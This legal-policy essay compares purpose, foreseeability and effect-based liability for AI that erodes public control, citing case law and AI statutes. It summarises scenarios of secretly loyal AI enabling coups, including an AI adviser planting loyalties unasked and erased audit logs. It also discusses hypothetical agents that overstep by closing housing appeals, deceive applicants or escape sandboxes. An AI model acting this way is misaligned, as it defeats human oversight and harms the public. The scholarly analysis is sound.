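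Suppose a consultant tells a city council that if it automates housing decisions, within two years nobody will be able to reopen a refusal. The council votes for the system anyway to save $3 million a year. A purpose rule would not cover this decision, because the council acted in spite of the loss of control. If the minutes show that the majority was tired of an appeals panel that kept siding with tenants, the council acted at least partly because of that loss. The rule would then apply, even though tenants end up in the same position in both cases.

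The *Feeney* test is easier for challengers to meet than Texas's "sole intent" test, since a partial aim is enough. The Court also referred to a decision-maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, which matters when control erodes slowly. A council may buy software to save money, discover that nobody can appeal any more, and renew the contract because it prefers not to face appeals. The council then has an unlawful purpose at renewal that it lacked when it bought the software.

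*Intent & Equal Protection* (*Law and Inequality*, 1983) argues that *Feeney* left the intent standard "virtually useless" as a test of race and gender discrimination. The complaint has some force, because legislators who know what their law will do can usually point to some other goal. It is a less persuasive objection to requiring purpose for a criminal offence. Feeney wanted a court to stop a state from using a hiring rule, and the demanding test left her with no remedy even though nobody risked prison. When the penalty is prison, there is a much better reason to spare people who merely accepted a bad side effect. A city might reasonably require purpose, as *Feeney* does, when deciding whom to prosecute, and use a lower standard to decide whether the appeals panel must be restored.

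### Hidden loyalties and seizures of power

A rule that requires purpose should work best against deliberate plots. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a handful of people could take over a state using AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. They might make an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, or keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

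Secret loyalty is the easiest case to prosecute. In one version, a chief executive has replaced most employees with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation designs its successors the same way, until secretly loyal systems control military robots. Saving money might explain a badly tested robot, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to hide from an army whose orders its robots will follow.

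Even here, the purpose may form too late, since Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity. An executive could plant the loyalty as insurance, with no plan to use it, and would not yet be trying to take control from the public. A drafter can deal with this by requiring purpose only for a more immediate result. The offence would be building a system for a public institution with the aim that it secretly obey somebody else, and prosecutors could charge it without waiting for a coup.

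The timing would be much worse under Texas's law. The attorney general cannot collect a civil penalty until someone deploys the system, but Forethought thinks the crucial time to stop a secret loyalty may come long before the military buys any AI system.

A purpose rule is harder to apply to open loyalty. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a country on bad terms with a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots should obey him as commander-in-chief. Under pressure to deliver, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first. Later he gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

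The officials in this story wanted a strong army quickly. The head of state may have wanted only what commanders normally want, and Forethought observes that loyal systems serve leaders' immediate interests "quite apart from any intentions they might have to seize power". A purpose rule would cover him only once he decided on the coup, when he would already have the robots. It would likewise not cover an executive who demands unmonitored access to his company's best models while his aim is only to be more productive.

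Most of Forethought's own remedies do not depend on anyone's motives. It wants developers to audit models for secret loyalties, militaries to buy from several suppliers, and governments to ensure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. An official who broke such a rule would be in the wrong even if his only aim was to simplify a contract.

### Proving what someone wanted

Purpose is hard to prove because few defendants announce an unlawful aim, and nearly every decision to remove a human reviewer has a respectable explanation. Courts are used to this problem. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), challengers said a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for a housing project because of race. The U.S. Supreme Court required proof that race was a motivating factor, but let the challengers use circumstantial evidence, such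 as the decision's impact, its history and any departure from normal procedure.

The challengers in *Arlington Heights* lost, so the method does not always succeed. But statistics are sometimes enough to show purpose. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused laundry permits to some 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants, and the Supreme Court inferred discrimination from that pattern without an admission from the city.

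A prosecutor could build a case about public control in the same way. The evidence might show that the council replaced its appeals panel with software a month after the panel blocked the mayor's favourite project, skipped the usual tender, and turned down a version of the software that kept the panel and cost no more. That last fact would be especially damaging, because the council could have had the same savings without removing the panel.

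AI may improve some of this evidence. A general who wanted soldiers to obey him over the constitution could sound them out in private and write nothing down. With an AI system, somebody has to supply instructions or training examples. If a government system's standing instructions put presidential directives ahead of court orders, that is hard to explain innocently, and the version history may show who added the line and when. Training records may show that a developer noticed a model cutting off appeals in tests and then increased the reward for doing it.

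Florida's complaint against OpenAI already cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A user's prompts are good evidence of what that user wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the company wanted. Many instructions are also ambiguous. An honest manager would type "Clear the backlog," and a dishonest one could type the same thing to hide their purpose.

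A plot that relies on AI may also have fewer witnesses. Conspirators used to need accomplices, who could confess or warn somebody. Forethought points out that a small group could have AI systems develop weapons without workers who might blow the whistle. An executive whose access nobody monitors may leave no logs, and if AI systems do the training, he may be able to have them remove evidence from the records too. Better records will make up for the missing witnesses only if the law requires people to keep them where the suspect cannot alter them.

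In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out that Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, bans only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. After a complaint through the official website, the attorney general can ask for a system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, and its inputs and outputs. For several of these, the Act mentions only a "high-level description", and someone planning a coup would not reveal the plan in one. Investigators can also ask for other documents they reasonably need, which could include prompts and training logs, but these may no longer exist because the Act does not require anyone to keep records.

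### When no human formed the aim

In a fictional scenario from Forethought, Nathan Reeves heads a centralised American AI project in 2030 and fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He gives the order, and combat robots eventually surround the White House. Although the adviser suggested the plan, Reeves acted with purpose because he adopted it. His fear of the Pentagon is no defence, because he chose secret loyalty as the means of addressing it.

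The case becomes much harder if Reeves tells the adviser only to keep the technology out of the wrong hands, and the adviser plants the loyalty without telling him. A formal test of intention might find that the system meant to do it but no human did. If Reeves had good reason to expect such a method and gained from it, a jury might infer that he wanted it. But he is not guilty under a purpose rule if the method surprised him. People with bad intentions could exploit this by giving capable systems vague goals and not asking how they pursue them.

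A definition that requires purpose also excludes people who had no bad intentions, such as the manager whose agent closed 1,100 housing appeals and the contractor who left the agent free to act on its own.

Most gradual erosion of human control also happens without anyone aiming for it. A prosecutor may occasionally find a council that renewed its AI contract in order to weaken that control, but even a complete record of every meeting and prompt would only confirm that the other councils wanted shorter queues.

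## Should it be enough that the harm was foreseeable?

Without proof that those councils wanted anything more than shorter queues, a law could still make them liable because they foresaw, or should have foreseen, that people would lose the means of contesting housing decisions. This rule would cover far more conduct than one that requires purpose. Unlike a rule based on effect alone, it would spare people who cause a harm that nobody could have expected.

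### Three degrees of foresight

Foresight means something different at each level of fault. The council that automated housing decisions despite its consultant's warning acted with knowledge, if the councillors believed her. If she had told them there was a one-in-four chance that nobody could reopen a refusal, and they had gone ahead without a good enough reason, they would have been reckless. If they had hired no consultant and never considered the question, they might have been negligent, because a careful council would have asked who could reopen a refusal once the clerks had left.

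A statute that requires the harm to be "foreseeable" therefore sets a negligence standard, while one that requires the defendant to have "foreseen" it sets a standard of at least recklessness. To prove that the councillors foresaw the harm, a prosecutor would need their minutes and emails. Both standards also allow for good reasons to take a risk. A one-in-four risk might be worth taking if the old system was leaving families on the street.

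Most of the law on foreseeability comes from civil cases, where ordinary carelessness is enough.

### How much of the harm must be foreseeable?

Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described, which lawyers call the level-of-generality problem. The contractor whose agent closed 1,100 housing appeals would say nobody had predicted that an agent with a Friday deadline would pick out people who had appealed before and close their cases for good. The applicants' lawyer would say anyone could have predicted that software with the power to close appeals would close some it shouldn't. Both descriptions are accurate, and the court's choice between them may decide the case. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes everything AI does as both unforeseeable and foreseeable.

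American courts use several levels of generality when deciding whether harm was foreseeable, depending on the state and the stage of the case. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, examines the three stages of a negligence claim at which foreseeability matters.

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall. It contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone in her position.

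The next stage is breach, where a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. Courts describe the foreseeable harm broadly at this stage. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers.

At the third stage, proximate cause, the jury decides whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness. Claimants can lose if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events, though courts are sometimes generous. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court treated the death as foreseeable.

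### The case for a broad category

Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often say they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. Abungu argues that developers created this opacity, which many scholars treat as a natural obstacle to finding fault. Engineers make what Abungu calls "abstraction choices" when they define a component by its inputs and outputs and leave other matters out, as the designer of a coffee machine ignores where the beans come from. Developers chose large neural networks over simpler, more transparent models because the networks perform better, and they chose training methods that reward results without specifying each step. Their product's unpredictability should therefore not excuse them from liability.

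Abungu answers three objections. The first is that opacity is intrinsic to the technology. Abungu replies that developers could still have given more weight to known risks when they designed it. The second is that companies spend money on interpretability, but Abungu regards this as repair work that comes second to performance. The third is that the whole industry builds models this way, but courts have long held that a common practice can be careless.

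The first answer is the weakest. A simple decision tree cannot do what a large language model does, so for many products the only transparent alternative is not to build them. Abungu's argument is stronger against the housing office, which could have ranked applications with a published points table.

Abungu proposes that courts keep existing law where it already favours injured people, as in Oregon, where judges in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage. Courts that inquire into duty in detail, such as New York's, would instead use a broad category in which any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent counts as foreseeable. (Misalignment means that a system pursues something its makers did not intend.) In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, they could do so only for extraordinary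 reasons such as national security. Juries would still examine the detailed facts when they decide breach and proximate cause.

Abungu illustrates this with a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the detailed approach, the family must show at the outset that this particular error was foreseeable. The developer replies that the error arose from an unusual interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and the judge may end the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's rule, the family would get past that stage because a malfunctioning agent has caused a personal injury. The developer could still win by showing the jury that it had tested the agent carefully.

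The strongest reply is an older argument by Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, which Abungu discusses. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm does not make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu responds that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, that compensating victims is a goal in itself, and that the rule might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

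Esper and Keating are right about precautions against a specific failure, but people can also take precautions against failures they can't describe in advance. The contractor could not have guessed which appeals the agent would close, but it could have required a clerk to approve every closure. The harm was foreseeable at that level of generality, so their argument doesn't apply to the contractor. It does apply to a developer that has already taken every sensible general precaution, for whom broader liability would work like a tax on selling the product.

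Not everyone thinks the law needs this reform. MacKenzie (2025), a retired judge, writes in *AI Tort Liability* that existing negligence principles are fully capable of dealing with AI. Others would change the question courts ask. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on the reason an AI system failed, which would require developers to record how they built it. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, would judge each party by how responsibly it acted, given what it knew of the system's tendencies. This approach would help with the housing appeals, where the developer had seen its model close slow cases in tests.

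Abungu's category covers only personal injury, partly because tort law has long protected bodies more strongly than money. A city that can no longer reopen its own decisions has suffered neither kind of loss. But a legislature could write a category into the statute instead of waiting for judges to decide how broadly to define the harm, for example "the loss of a working appeal through the misuse or malfunction of an AI system". A deployer would then have to foresee that kind of loss, but not how it would happen.

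### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a person negligent. Every bus company can foresee that one of its buses will eventually hit someone, but the company is at fault only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. The best-known test for whether a precaution was required comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the harm (P) and the size of the loss (L). Not taking the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

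Suppose a firm runs an AI system for a public agency. Monitoring it would cost $2 million. Without monitoring, there is a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, so the expected loss is $5 million. This is more than monitoring would cost, so the firm is negligent if it doesn't monitor.

This assumes that monitoring removes the whole risk. If it removed half, it would prevent $2.5 million of expected loss and still be worth buying. If it removed a third, it would prevent about $1.7 million, and the firm could reasonably do without it. The answer also depends on how a court values the loss, and there is no agreed way to put a price on a working appeals system. If a court valued the public's loss of control at $150 million, the expected loss would be $1.5 million and the firm would not be negligent.

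American courts use a similar comparison for products. The newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence than to strict liability.

### A thousand deployers

The formula fails when many firms cause the harm together. Suppose 1,000 deployers use AI to make public decisions, and all of them drop human review, which each could have kept for $20,000. If 500 or more drop it, the public suffers a single loss of $500 million, perhaps because too few trained reviewers remain to take the work back.

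A court that applied the Hand formula to any one of them would ask what its restraint would have achieved.

| Other deployers that drop review | What happens if this one keeps it | Loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | There is no harm either way | $0 |
| 499 | It prevents the harm | $500 million |
| 999 | The harm happens anyway | $0 |

The last row describes the actual case. Keeping review would have cost the firm $20,000 and prevented nothing, so the firm was not negligent, and neither were the other 999. Yet all 1,000 firms could have kept review for a total of $20 million, a twenty-fifth of the loss. Review at just 501 of them would have prevented the loss, at a cost of about $10 million.

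Foreseeability doesn't help here, since every firm could have foreseen the loss. Uncertainty about what the other firms will do helps only within a narrow range of probabilities. Suppose each of the other 999 firms decides independently and has a 50% chance of dropping review. The chance that exactly 499 do so is about 2.5%, so one firm's restraint prevents an expected loss of over $12 million, and dropping review is plainly negligent. If each is 60% likely to drop review, the expected benefit of restraint falls to about one cent, so the duty to keep review disappears just as dropping it becomes common.

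A legislature could solve this by having courts compare the cost of a precaution with each firm's share of the loss that would result if every deployer skipped the precaution. Here the precaution costs $20,000 and each firm's share of the loss is $500,000, so every firm that dropped review would be negligent.

Under shared standards, a regulator or standards body would make this comparison once, in advance, for the whole group and require every firm to keep a certain amount of review. A firm that fell below the standard would be at fault, whatever the others did. But an industry that writes its own standard may approve what it already does. If 900 of the 1,000 firms have dropped review, they are unlikely to vote to bring it back.

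Courts could also divide the loss after it happens. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman was harmed by a drug her mother took during pregnancy but could not show which company had made it. California's Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the major manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule would charge each of the 1,000 deployers $500,000. A firm that could avoid this charge by spending $20,000 on review would have a good reason to keep the review.

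But *Sindell* dealt with uncertainty about who had caused an injury. In the deployers' case everybody knows who dropped review, and no single firm's decision determined the outcome. A court would need a new rule that made dropping review wrongful. Under the market-share rule, nobody is liable until the harm occurs. In theory 499 firms could drop review without liability, which would leave the public one firm's decision away from the loss. A shared standard would keep a larger safety margin, and it would not require anyone to value the loss in court.

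Either approach requires somebody to count the offices that have dropped human review. A housing manager cannot judge the combined risk without knowing whether 50 or 900 other offices have done so. Requiring each office to tell a regulator when it removes human review would be a small burden, and the regulator could publish the total.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed the clearest American example of an AI law based on foreseeability, then replaced it before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and essential government services.

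The act also required deployers to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of recognised frameworks, including one from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had to assess each system's impact at least once a year. If a company met the act's requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, but the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

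The act was originally due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, but in 2025 they could agree only to delay it until June 2026. The AI company xAI then sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to industry pressure, the lawsuit and complaints that the original act was too complex. No court had to decide what "reasonably foreseeable" meant in the original act.

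Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the general duty of care and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Developers must instead tell deployers about "known" harmful uses, limitations and risks. What a developer "reasonably should know" matters only in deciding which software updates require a notice. Deployers must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision about them, and explain the system's role if the decision goes against them. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, which Texas's AI law does not require.

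The new act also divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. A developer is not liable under that section if a deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or contracted for. This rule concerns the parties behind a single system, so it would not help divide fault among 1,000 separate deployers.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* on 20 November that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later, because the court in xAI's case ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations that occur before its ruling on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after it. The order also covers the replacement law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in force in October.

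The attorney general has also said that his office will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement isn't binding and doesn't define those violations. If the office keeps to it, a law originally based on foreseeable risks will at first be enforced much like an intent rule.

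Neither version of the law would do much to address the loss of public control in the 1,100 closed appeals. The 2024 act concerned discrimination against protected groups, which do not include people who have appealed before. Under the new act, the developer would probably not have to disclose its model's tendency to close slow cases, because it sold a general-purpose agent and did not know anyone was using it for appeals.

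The new act's most useful provision, which does not depend on foresight, lets people who receive an adverse decision ask for "meaningful human review" by a trained person who has authority to override the system and does not simply accept its output. If this right applied to the housing appeals, the contractor could hardly defend closures that nobody could reopen. However, deployers must provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An office that has let all its reviewers go could argue that hiring new ones would cost too much, so the right may be weakest in the offices where people most need it.

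### What would a reasonable AI system do?

A court could also judge the system's own behaviour by an external standard. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that researchers build and test AI systems to behave as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. This standard differs from average behaviour, since many drivers occasionally text at the wheel but a reasonable driver does not. Rane argues that the kind of mistakes a system makes matters as well as the number. Reasonable mistakes are ones that people can understand, work around and limit.

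The negligence standard does not depend on the defendant's own abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's land. The neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. When it burned and the fire spread, his lawyers argued that he had used his best judgment. The court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man. On this view, a developer could not excuse its system by saying that it had performed as well as it could.

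Under this standard, the system's conduct in the housing appeals was clearly unreasonable, even if no person could have foreseen it. A reasonable clerk told to get the backlog below 500 by Friday would not permanently close 1,100 appeals. She would say the target was impossible or ask what her manager meant. The system's mistake was also worse because the closures were final.

Holding the deployer liable for that conduct, as an employer is liable for a clerk's, would close the gap in liability that opens when software replaces employees. But this would no longer be a foreseeability rule for the deployer, which could be liable even after taking every precaution.

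Comparing the system with other AI systems would be more lenient than comparing it with a human. If every agent on the market closes slow cases when told to shorten a queue, this one is average but still not reasonable. The human comparison has a different weakness, which is that people can lose the ability to check a system's work even if it acts reasonably in each case. For example, a system could write each refusal letter as carefully as the best clerk, and 1,000 offices could still end up with nobody who can check the letters.

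### Incidents as notice

Vaughan's warnings mattered because they made the risk hard to overlook. Published incident reports do the same for AI. The first time an agent escapes from a test environment, its developer may fairly claim that nobody expected it. Once a company or a government institute publishes a report on the escape, the next developer is expected to have read it. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that claimants can already point to widely recognised categories of AI risk, such as misuse and overreliance, to show that a general type of harm was foreseeable.

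Evaluations and safety reports can make a harm foreseeable even if no one has been hurt. A published test in which a model closes the slowest cases puts every developer of similar models on notice. A company's own warnings can also count against it, as California's complaint against OpenAI shows. But a general warning shows only that a general kind of harm was foreseeable. *Gradual Disempowerment* warned in 2025 that automating the state may weaken public control. A court would need more specific evidence before it held that a particular housing office should have expected to lose its appeals process.

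Slow losses of control produce few incident reports, so later offices can keep saying that they had no warning. Regular checks would provide warnings. For example, a city could try once a year to reverse a sample of automated decisions by hand and publish how many it could reverse.

If test results can later prove fault, companies have a reason not to test. That reason is stronger under a rule that requires knowledge or recklessness, because a developer that runs no tests may escape liability unless a court finds willful blindness. Colorado's new disclosure duty has this problem, because a developer that finds fewer risks has fewer "known" risks to report. A negligence rule gives developers less reason to avoid testing. If a reasonable developer would have tested, the failure to test is itself a fault, and the court can ask what the test would have shown.

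Colorado's 2024 act gave testing some protection but required developers to report some results. Using a system solely to test it for discrimination did not count as discrimination. But if a developer's tests showed that a system already in use had probably discriminated against people, the developer had to tell the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days. Documents that a developer gave the attorney general on request were exempt from the state's open records law.

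A statute on control-eroding conduct could require tests before deployment and penalise firms that skip them. It could also stop the state from using a test result as evidence of fault if the developer promptly disclosed the problem and fixed it. Similarly, a claimant in an American court generally cannot use an owner's repair of a staircase after an accident to prove that the owner was careless before it. The protection should not cover a developer that finds a dangerous tendency and keeps selling the model unchanged, since that developer actually foresaw the harm.

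## Should the effect alone be enough?

A legislature could leave out foresight as well and make liability depend on what happened. Nobody would then have to search the housing office's minutes or decide what a careful council would have expected. People often call any such rule strict liability, but the term covers at least three kinds of rule, and an argument for one may give little support to the others.

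### Three kinds of no-fault rule

A prohibition defined by effect forbids conduct that has, or is likely to have, a certain result. If a statute banned AI systems that leave people unable to contest public decisions, a regulator could order the housing office to switch off its system before anyone had lost a home.

Under strict civil liability, the office may run the system but has to pay for any damage the system does, however careful the office was. The same rule applies to a firm that blasts rock with dynamite.

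The third kind is a regulatory offence with a due-diligence defence. The prosecutor proves that the forbidden thing happened, and the court convicts unless the defendant proves that it took all reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted this approach in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), after an Ontario city hired a company to dispose of its rubbish and the disposal site polluted nearby streams. The court thought it unjust to convict someone who had taken every reasonable precaution, but it required the defendant to prove those precautions because the defendant usually knows best what they were.

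| Rule | What the other side has to prove | Does taking care help the office? | What the office faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition defined by effect | The system has the forbidden effect, or probably will | No, unless the statute says so | An order to stop, or a fine |
| Strict civil liability | The system caused the claimant's loss | No | Damages |
| Offence with a due-diligence defence | The forbidden thing happened | Yes, if the office can prove it | Usually a fine |

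The last row is close to negligence but reverses the burden of proof. That matters with AI because an applicant whose appeal has vanished doesn't know what tests the contractor ran. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats regulatory fines and civil damages as separate ways to make companies bear the cost of AI harms.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The best-known effect-based prohibition in AI law is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. It bans certain manipulative AI systems, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

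- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

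Suppose the housing office adds a chatbot that answers questions about appeals. The vendor trained it to keep the queue short, and although nobody asked it to lie, it learns to tell people falsely that they will lose their place on the waiting list if they appeal. Hundreds of people drop appeals they would have won, and some of them end up homeless.

On the Commission's reading, the absence of a human plan would not be a defence for the vendor or the office. Under the guidelines, intent is enough to meet the third condition but is not required, and they note that a system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The word "purposefully" does not make intent a requirement either, because the guidelines apply it to techniques that "objectively aim" to control behaviour. They also accept that the objective may belong to the system itself, which is a modest form of functional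 intent.

Carelessness still matters under the guidelines. One of their examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until they have heart attacks. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this. Under the guidelines, it is enough that the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and that the provider "has not taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures". The guidelines also treat whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm as particularly relevant to whether it was "reasonably likely". They exclude harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor foresee.

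So the Commission treats a ban worded in terms of effect somewhat like a negligence rule. That reading may not last. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "effect" more literally.

Under either reading, the ban would miss most conduct that erodes human control. The original ranking system discarded appeals without influencing anybody's behaviour, so it used no manipulative technique. The harms that count are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. Damage to society can make these worse, but the guidelines do not list it as enough by itself. They also call for the ban to be read narrowly because the fines are so high, and they exclude lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives accurate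 information. An honest AI system could therefore legally persuade a council to abolish its appeals panel.

### The Voting Rights Act's results test

American voting law offers a closer precedent, because it protects a share in self-government and because Congress has already tried replacing intent with effect.

Since 1911, Mobile, Alabama, had elected its three city commissioners at large, meaning every voter in the city voted for every seat. About a third of the residents were Black, and no Black candidate had ever won. This can happen without anyone cheating. In a city with 60,000 white voters, 40,000 Black voters and five council seats, the white voters' candidates win every seat if the two groups prefer different candidates and everyone votes for all five. If the city is instead divided into five equal districts and most Black voters live near each other, Black voters could be the majority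 in two.

In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Black voters who had challenged Mobile's electoral system. A plurality held that the voters had to prove a discriminatory purpose, and that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 added nothing to that constitutional requirement. The challengers won at a retrial in 1982, but only after historians testified about the motives of long-dead politicians.

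Congress amended section 2 that year to forbid any voting practice that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the right to vote on account of race. The Senate committee behind the change said that proving intent was "inordinately difficult" and needlessly divisive, since challengers had to accuse officials, or whole communities, of racism. Its main objection was that intent was the wrong question, because voters shut out of politics today are no better off if the people who designed the system meant well. The same argument could apply to the applicants who cannot reopen a housing refusal.

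A results test needs some way to tell a bad result from a mere disappointment. The amended section asked whether, on the "totality of circumstances", minority voters had less opportunity than others to take part in politics and elect candidates of their choice. It expressly gave no group a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court required challengers to a districting plan to show three things first:

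- The minority was large and concentrated enough to be a majority in another district.
- Its members tended to vote alike.
- White voters usually voted as a bloc that defeated the minority's candidates.

The first requirement was important because it made challengers produce an alternative map, so a court could compare the state's map with one the state could have drawn.

Section 2 also had a mild remedy. A state that lost had to change its map or its method of election, but no official went to prison for drawing the map. A test that disregards intent is much easier to defend when the only consequence is that the government must fix the system.

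The test lasted more than forty years before *Louisiana v. Callais* removed most of its force in redistricting cases. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, a federal court held in 2022 that Louisiana's new congressional map probably violated the Act because it lacked a second majority-Black district. Louisiana added one, and other voters challenged the revised map as a racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three on 29 April 2026.

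The majority held that section 2 applies only where the evidence supports "a strong inference" that the state "intentionally" gave minority voters less opportunity "because of their race". The last phrase echoes *Feeney*'s test of purpose. According to JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026), challengers must now draw their alternative maps without using race as a criterion, while still meeting the state's other goals, such as protecting incumbents. They must also show that party loyalty cannot explain why Black and white voters choose different candidates.

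Discriminatory intent is very hard to show where most Black voters support one party, because a legislature can say it was trying to beat Democrats, much as a housing office can say it was trying to shorten a queue. Justice Kagan, in a dissent quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling*, wrote that requiring proof of intent makes section 2 "all but a dead letter". Pamela Karlan argues in Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* that the Court reduced the section to a restatement of the constitutional ban on purposeful discrimination, although its text still refers to results. Bedillion (2026), in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*, reports that *Callais* soon wiped out a court victory by Black voters in Mississippi that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court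 under fairer maps.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the majority objected that lower courts had applied section 2 in a way that forced states into race-based discrimination, which the Constitution forbids. A housing office that restores human review to satisfy a statute does not have to classify anybody by race, so that conflict would not arise. The case therefore does not show that American courts will turn every effect test back into an intent test. The safer lesson is that a statute should define the result it covers. "Results in" left judges to decide what counted as a bad result, and a later court decided differently. A statute that describes the result concretely, such as a refusal that no official has the power to reopen, would leave less room for reinterpretation.

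### The argument from dangerous activities

The case for strict civil liability goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). Rylands, an English mill owner, had contractors build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts underneath and flooded the mine of his neighbour, Fletcher. Rylands had not been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay, on the principle that a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at his own risk.

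Deven Desai, a professor of business law, applies this rule to AI in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). Desai suggests that a lawyer could use it against a company that loses control of software it was supposed to keep in a sandbox. The companies' own warnings would support the case, and Desai points to the many pages on extraordinary risks in Anthropic's October filing for its public offering. The theory suits the Hugging Face attack well because it does not require intent, as in the case of Rylands, who did not intend to flood a mine. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that OpenAI intended its agents to enter anyone's computers.

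American courts now use the terms "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities. To qualify under the most recent Restatement, an influential summary of tort law, an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it doesn't qualify because it is in common usage.

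Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI to blasting or keeping a tiger. Weil thinks it plainly meets the condition that an activity not be in common usage, because very few organisations have the computing resources to train such models. He expects the real dispute to be over how much risk remains after reasonable care. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that developers have partly conceded that such risk remains by describing guardrails as useful but imperfect. Porcaro adds that a jury in a negligence case may have to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care would have been, which strict liability makes unnecessary.

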